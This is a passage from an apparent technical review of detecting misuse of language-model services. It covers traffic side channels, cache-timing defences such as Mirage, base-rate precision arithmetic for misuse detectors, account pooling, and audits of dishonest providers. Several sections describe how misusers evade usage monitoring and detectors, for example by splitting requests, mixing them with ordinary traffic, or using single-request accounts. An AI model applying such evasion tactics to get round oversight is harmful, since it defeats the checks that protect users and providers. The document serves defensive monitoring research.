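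Zhang and colleagues then simulated stronger defences and again measured how often they could identify the topic. Padding made the sizes useless and left only the number of tokens that arrived together. This protected GPT almost completely, with accuracy falling to 10–11%, about the same as guessing. It protected DeepSeek only weakly. Accuracy there was still 73% for medical topics and 54–55% for legal ones, because DeepSeek's model predicts several tokens at once and the size of each group depends on the text.

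Adding fake packets usually had little effect on accuracy until there were many of them. When there were as many fake packets as real ones, accuracy fell to between 12% and 39%. These results are erratic, though. In one setting, accuracy rose from 69% to 94% when the share of fake packets rose from 1% to 5%. Extra noise should not make a topic easier to identify, so some of the low figures may come from classifiers that failed to train properly. A more persistent eavesdropper might therefore do better.

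### Changing the prompt

A user can also change the traffic by changing what the model writes. Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions before and after each prompt while keeping its meaning. This cut their classifier's accuracy at identifying which of ten models was in use from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature reduced accuracy to between 75.0% and 88.8%, depending on the setting.

The classifier was trained only on the original prompts at a fixed temperature. These results therefore show how much its accuracy falls when conditions change after training, and an eavesdropper who retrained it on reworded prompts would probably recover some of that accuracy. McDonald and Bar Or tested padding more stringently in this respect, because they apparently trained their classifier on padded traffic. The rewording experiment also measured only whether the classifier could identify the model,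 not whether rewording hides a request's topic or purpose.

Pouryousef and colleagues argue that a defence has to change the whole traffic pattern, because sizes, timing and bursts carry overlapping information, and hiding one still leaves that information in the others. They base this on experiments that removed features from the classifier, and did not test network padding or batching.

### Cache timing and what Mirage proves

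A shared cache needs a different defence, because the eavesdropper is another customer who times their own requests. A provider can give each customer a separate cache, but then the server repeats work it could have reused. In tests by Yan and Zhang, separate caches raised the typical wait for the first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters.

The proposed alternative, Mirage, keeps the cache shared and counts how many different continuations a customer tries after the same sensitive opening. The first continuation gets a reply at normal speed. If a second follows soon after, Mirage starts to delay that customer's replies so that a cached prompt takes as long as an uncached one. It delays every token in the reply by the same amount, because if it held back only the first, the next few would arrive in a telltale burst.

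Yan and Zhang tested three published attacks on three models. Without a defence, the success rate was as high as 92%, and with the Mirage defence it was never above 0.4%. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an ordinary user waited 150 milliseconds for the first token and someone probing the cache waited 418. Delaying every sensitive request would have made both wait about 417 milliseconds.

Counting guesses works because this kind of attack needs many of them. If the small chance of error that an attacker might accept is ignored, the minimum is:

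probes needed ≥ uncertainty about the secret, in bits / information per probe, in bits

A secret with a million equally likely values has about 20 bits of uncertainty, so an attacker who learns one bit per probe needs at least 20 probes. Once the delays begin, each probe reveals at most δ bits, where δ measures how much the timing of cached and uncached prompts still differs, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). Yan and Zhang estimate δ at about 0.06, which would raise the minimum to more than 330 probes.

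They call the defence provable, but the proof depends on three assumptions:

- Mirage has recognised the opening as sensitive, counts every guess against that same opening, and has already begun the delays.
- Once the arrival time of the first token is known, the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more about the cache.
- The first-token times of cached and uncached prompts differ by no more than δ.

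The third assumption covers most of what a customer would want proved. Mathematically, little information leaks if δ is small, but whether it is small has to be measured. Yan and Zhang trained a classifier on repeated measurements to tell cached from uncached prompts. Its AUROC was 0.96 without Mirage and 0.53 with it, and they derived their δ estimate of 0.06 from the second figure. Their formula calls for balanced accuracy rather than AUROC, so the estimate is approximate. They also acknowledge that a better classifier could reveal a larger difference.

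The guarantee does not cover the first guess, which goes through without delay. It also does not cover leaks through token counts, so Mirage would not stop a relay's customer from reading the number of cached tokens in a usage record, as in the *KeyPooling* study.

### Misusers who try to look ordinary

Padding does not hide misuse from the provider. If the provider pads a 600-token reply to twice its size, an eavesdropper will misjudge its length, but the usage record will still list 600 output tokens. A user can change the evidence available to both by asking for the same text in three parts. The eavesdropper then sees three shorter replies, and the provider records three requests of about 200 output tokens each.

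A provider can thus protect its customers from eavesdroppers without weakening its own search for misuse. For the same reason, a failed attack on padded traffic is not evidence that misusers can escape usage monitoring. The rewording experiment changed the requests themselves, so it would have changed the provider's records too, but Pouryousef and colleagues measured only what a network observer could infer.

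No public study seems to have measured how much less misuse a detector based on usage records catches when people lengthen, shorten, split or mix their requests to avoid it. A useful test would report recall before and after the change, at the same false positive rate. It would also report the extra tokens, extra time and failed work that the disguise caused the misuser, because the defender partly succeeds if avoiding detection makes misuse much slower.

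Incident reports document real attempts to disguise misuse. In the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described, operators spread requests over thousands of accounts and mixed them with unrelated customers' traffic. The group behind the 2025 spying campaign split its work into tasks that looked innocent. The reports don't include how long each disguise delayed detection, and they would not cover disguises that prevented detection entirely.

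How easily an attacker can disguise misuse probably depends on its type. Guessing a secret from a cache takes many attempts at the same opening, so Mirage can count them. Distillation takes many replies in total, even when they are spread across accounts, so a provider that can link the accounts can still examine the total. A fraudulent email takes one short request, and its token count may look ordinary without any disguise.

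Ansari's ratings are the only broad assessment of how well token accounting resists different adversaries. They cover four roles, each at three levels of capability, for a total of 12 combinations. The roles are the model's developer, the deployer (the company that runs the service), the user, and someone who retrains the model.

| Method | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
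| Token accounting | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Accounting for reasoning and cached tokens | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Account identity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Rate limits | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Filters on the model's output | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Ansari cautions that the methods are ready only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. A user can change how many tokens a request needs, but the provider still counts them.

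The token count is less trustworthy when the company reporting it is the adversary. Ansari finds no method adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a dishonest provider could overstate hidden reasoning tokens by an average of 1,469% without detection in the most permissive auditing system they tested.

This matters little to an honest provider that searches its own records for misuse, but more to a regulator who receives those records from the provider, or to a customer who sees only the figures a reseller passes on. Hoque and colleagues conclude that an outsider needs evidence the provider does not control, such as a repeat of the computation by a third party, a report from tamper-resistant hardware, or a cryptographic proof. Ansari estimates that the hardware option is two to three years from use in ordinary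 model services, and that cryptographic proofs need five to ten more years of research.

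## Calculations of what an alert means when misuse is rare

A detector can do well in a test and still produce almost nothing but false alarms in use. If a detector again has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, 64% of its alerts are correct when one request in ten is misuse, but only 1.6% are correct when one request in 1,000 is misuse.

### The formula and its history

Precision depends on the recall *r*, the false positive rate *f* and the base rate *p*. Out of *N* requests, *pN* are misuse, and the detector raises an alert on *r* × *pN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* requests are harmless, and they produce *f* × (1 − *p*)*N* false alerts. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts cancels *N*:

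precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

This is Bayes' theorem, and it is often easier to use in the form of odds:

odds that an alert is correct = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *r* / *f*

For the detector above, *r*/*f* is 16, so an alert multiplies the odds of misuse by 16. Odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, but odds of 1 to 999 become only 16 to 999. For half the alerts to be correct at that base rate, *r*/*f* would have to be 999. (Del Rosario's detector, with its 66.7% false positive rate, has a ratio slightly below 1, so its alerts make misuse a little less likely.)

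*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows how the base-rate fallacy applies to computer security. The fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. In the paper's medical example, a test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

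Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It logs a million records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of one in 100,000, there is about one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of the alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of the alarms are still correct. But if the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are correct, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

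Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms, not by how well it recognises intrusions. In this scenario, the false positive rate would have to be below one in 100,000 events. The published rates for detectors that flag unusual behaviour were at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to the required rate, but it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests. Most metadata rules work by flagging unusual behaviour.

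Axelsson assumed the base rate in the scenario and found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. That limit matters less today if a language model checks the alerts first, but each check still costs money and exposes a customer's text to further review.

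### Adversarial requests at lower base rates

In the traffic benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, the classifiers had a recall of 71.2% for adversarial requests and a false positive rate of about 7.2%. If both rates stay the same while adversarial requests become rarer, a million requests produce these alerts:

| Adversarial share | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
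| 1 in 6, as in the test | 118,600 | 60,100 | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,100 | 71,400 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 710 | 72,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 71 | 72,100 | 0.1% |

The number of false alerts barely changes across the last three rows because nearly all the traffic in each is harmless. An operator who saw only the total number of alerts could hardly tell these services apart.

The 7.2% false positive rate is an average over five kinds of harmless request, and a real service would have a different mix. The classifiers mislabelled 12% of technical explanations and 9% of logic questions as adversarial, but an average of only about 5% of summaries, code and mathematics. At a base rate of one in 1,000, precision would be about 0.6% on a service that only explained technical subjects and 1.4% on one that handled only the other three. Both are too low to justify action against a customer.

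The same detector looks better if it is used only to choose which requests to read. It would skip about 93% of harmless traffic and miss 29% of adversarial requests. If one request in 1,000 is adversarial, a reader would find one adversarial request in every hundred flagged, compared with one in every thousand without the detector. The detector would still flag nearly 73,000 requests per million, which would take about 1,200 hours to read at a minute each, so another program would have to do the reading.

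Providers already use two-stage screening, but their first stage usually has better information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a small model read every exchange and passed about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. That share is similar to the 7.2%, but the researchers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from their internal tests. The second stage can't recover anything the first stage misses, so a first stage that misses 29% of its targets sacrifices a lot of detection to save computation.

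### What a test with no false alarms can prove

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or accounted for the rarity of misuse by projecting their results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. The projected precision of 10.5% for four models suggests about one false alarm per 2,340 harmless conversations.

McDonald and Bar Or don't state the size of the test set. (Their description of the method assigns all the harmless conversations to training and validation, which can't be quite right.) But several of their other projections at 50% recall fit the same number:

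| False alarms in 2,340 | Precision at 50% recall, calculated | Models with this published value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8 |
| 1 | 10.5% | 4 |
| 2 | 5.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 1 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 2 |

This is an inference, and one nearby value, 3.2% for a Llama model, doesn't fit unless that model had a smaller test set.

If the true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent harmless tests is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5%:

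upper bound on *f* ≈ 3 / *n* = 3 / 2,340 ≈ 0.13%

At a false positive rate of 0.13%, 20,000 harmless conversations would produce about 26 false alarms for every target conversation caught, and precision would be about 4%. A perfect score in the test is therefore compatible with a precision anywhere from about 4% to 100% at that base rate.

The best guess is lower than the upper bound. If the projections are medians of five trials, as the main scores are, at least three trials had no false alarms, and the bound should be somewhat lower. But pooling the eight models with perfect scores as if they were eight separate tests would be wrong, because all the models received questions from the same Quora sample.

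It would take about 60,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that precision is at least 50%, and about 540,000 to show that it is at least 90%. The larger dataset that McDonald and Bar Or collected for GPT-4o had roughly 109,000 harmless conversations. If they had set aside a fifth of those for testing and found no false alarms, they could have shown with the same confidence only that precision was at least about 27% at 50% recall. They published AUPRC for that dataset, but no projection.

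*IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on catching model providers that secretly cut corners, describes the same problem. Its detector raised no false alarms in thousands of tests, which the paper says makes measuring the false positive rate directly infeasible. The paper still puts the rate below one in 100,000, a figure that can't come from counting errors in so few tests.

### Why busy accounts trigger alerts

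Some rules test many replies and flag the account if any one of them is unusual. The chance of a false alert then grows with the number of replies. Suppose a rule flags an account when its longest reply exceeds the account's mean by more than two standard deviations, the test that Splunk applies to token counts. If lengths follow a normal distribution, a single harmless reply stays below the threshold 97.7% of the time. For *n* independent replies,

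chance of a false alert = 1 − 0.977ⁿ

Real reply lengths are usually skewed, with many short replies and a few very long ones. The last column below applies if the logarithm of reply length follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, the same spread as in the example of jailbreak prompts.

| Harmless replies | False alerts, normal lengths | False alerts, skewed lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 35% |
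| 30 | 50% | 72% |
| 100 | 90% | 99% |

If one account in 1,000 is misused and the rule catches every misused account, its precision after 100 replies is about 0.1%, only slightly better than picking accounts at random.

Skew can also reduce the number of alerts, because a few enormous replies can raise the standard deviation so much that hardly anything exceeds the threshold. An account that writes equal numbers of 200-token answers and 2,000-token reports has a mean of 1,100 tokens and a standard deviation of 900. A threshold two standard deviations above the mean is then 2,900 tokens, and neither kind of reply triggers an alert. Real accounts also tend to do similar work for a while and then switch, which breaks the assumption that reply lengths are independent.

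The table assumes that the rule uses the account's true mean and standard deviation. Splunk's rule estimates both from the replies it is testing, which reduces false alerts for accounts with few replies but not for those with many. If reply lengths are normally distributed, it would flag about 12% of harmless accounts after ten replies, about half after 30 and more than 90% after 100. The rule also runs every hour, so a harmless program that received 30 replies an hour would have about a 50% chance of an alert each time and would almost certainly trigger at least one in a working day. Given these figures, it makes sense that Splunk has each alert add points to a risk score instead of opening a case.

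A stricter threshold would reduce the problem. If reply lengths are normally distributed, the threshold would have to be about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean to flag only 1% of harmless accounts after 100 replies. It would also miss more of the moderately long replies that come from misuse.

### Combining signals

A second signal can raise precision a great deal if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a provider had several detectors as good as the benchmark's classifier, and acted only when all of them raised an alert. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the results would be:

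| Detectors that must agree | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 71% | 7.2% | 1% |
| Two, independent | 51% | 0.52% | 9% |
| Three, independent | 36% | 0.037% | 49% |
| Three copies of the same detector | 71% | 7.2% | 1% |

Independence here means that, among harmless requests, a false alert from one detector doesn't make a false alert from another more likely, and that the same holds for correct alerts among misuse requests. Each independent detector then multiplies the odds by its own *r*/*f*. Even in this ideal case, three detectors miss almost two-thirds of the misuse, and half of their alerts are wrong.

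Usage metadata provides few independent signals. Longer replies have more output tokens, take more time and cost more, so if a harmless request to translate a novel looks suspicious on one of these measures, it will probably look suspicious on all three. Pouryousef and colleagues found this kind of overlap. They could identify a request's category with 42.2% accuracy using only the rate at which data arrived, but removing that rate from the full set of reply features lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Removing packet sizes lowered it by 8.3 points and removing timing lowered it by 7.3, so those two each contributed information that the other features lacked.

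Metadata might be more useful when combined with a detector that reads the text. A hypothetical content classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 47% if one request in 1,000 were misuse. Flagging only the requests that the benchmark's traffic classifier also flags would raise precision to 90% and lower recall to 64%, if the two classifiers' errors were independent. But the errors could be correlated. The harmless requests that the content classifier wrongly flags could be mostly borderline questions that the model refuses, and short refusals could also look adversarial in the traffic. If the traffic classifier repeated half of the content classifier's false alarms, precision would rise only to 56%, with the same loss of recall. No public study appears to have measured how often the two kinds of classifier share false alarms.

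The published successes combine detectors with some form of access to the content. Both examples use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state while it processes a request. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes picked up partly different information from classifiers that read the text, and the two worked better together. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation.

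Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They accepted the probe's result when its score was very high or very low, and sent uncertain cases to a language model. The combination needed the language model for less than 10% of requests and missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, although the error bars were wide. Instead of requiring the two detectors to agree, this method uses each one for the cases it is better at. A metadata score could replace the probe only if its extreme values were reliable, and nothing in the experiments on token counts suggests that they are. The researchers also warn that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the detector.

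### Judging whole accounts

Grouping alerts by account raises the base rate but doesn't improve precision by itself. In Axelsson's installation, two intrusions affecting two of about 24 users would give a base rate of 8% per user, compared with two in 100,000 events. But the detector would still raise the same false alarms, and each would still be assigned to an account.

Requiring repeated alerts raises precision. Suppose each account sends 30 requests, one account in 1,000 sends only adversarial ones, and the provider investigates accounts with at least ten alerts. With the benchmark's error rates, an adversarial account would average 21 alerts and almost always be investigated. A harmless account would average two, and only about three in 100,000 would reach ten. Precision would be about 97%, compared with 1% for a single alert.

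This calculation assumes that a harmless user's false alerts are independent, which is optimistic because people tend to repeat the same kind of task. Suppose 1% of harmless accounts, perhaps belonging to teachers who write logic puzzles, do work that triggers an alert half the time. Nearly all of these accounts would reach ten alerts, and precision would fall from 97% to about 9%. Collecting more requests from them would only strengthen the provider's false belief that they are misusing the model.

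Pooling also works only when misuse makes up a large part of an account's activity. Someone who mixed three adversarial requests with 27 ordinary ones would average about four alerts and usually escape notice. If a person opens an account, sends one harmful request and leaves, the provider has nothing to pool.

*IMMACULATE* shows how well pooling can work when these conditions hold, though it tests for misconduct by the provider. Its detector caught between 1.3% and 9.7% of requests that a provider had run in a cheaper, less precise number format. The proposed audit checks about 3,000 requests a day, and the provider passes if there are no more than three alerts. If a provider cheats on every request and the detector catches 1% of them, the audit would average 30 alerts a day, and the chance of three or fewer is below one in a billion. If the detector wrongly flags one in 100,000 honest requests,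 an honest provider would fail on about three days in 100 million. But at the same 1% detection rate, a provider that cheated on one request in ten would average three alerts and pass on about 65% of days.

### Published evidence on the base rate

All these calculations need a base rate, but no major provider seems to publish the share of its requests or accounts that are misuse. Public chat collections are a poor substitute. LMSYS-Chat-1M, for example, contains a million conversations from 2023, but they come from websites where people tested and compared models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that users there front-loaded adversarial and sexually explicit prompts. Bad requests are probably much more common in that collection than on a service people use for work.

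Alert rates can help set an upper limit on how common misuse is. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so the misuse it caught made up at most 0.05% of traffic, even if every alert was correct. If it caught at least half of the requests it was designed to detect, those requests made up no more than one in 1,000. This limit applies to requests about weapons of mass destruction on one company's service, and fraud or hacking could be much more common.

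An alert rate is a poor estimate of the base rate of misuse. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. The company presented this mainly as a reduction in false positives. If nearly all the removed cases were false positives, precision for biology before the update was at most about 15%.

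The number of banned accounts is the closest thing to a public count of misuse. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The previous edition of the page gives 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Much of this roughly eightfold rise is probably due to changes in detection, or to operators who open accounts in bulk, and Anthropic doesn't separate these causes. It also doesn't give the total number of accounts, so the count can't be converted into a rate. The bans cover breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries as well as harmful requests.

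Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, which is 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. Neither percentage measures how often the company bans innocent users. There were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Many of the people who didn't appeal presumably knew why they had been banned, but some may have been innocent and found it easier to switch to another chatbot.
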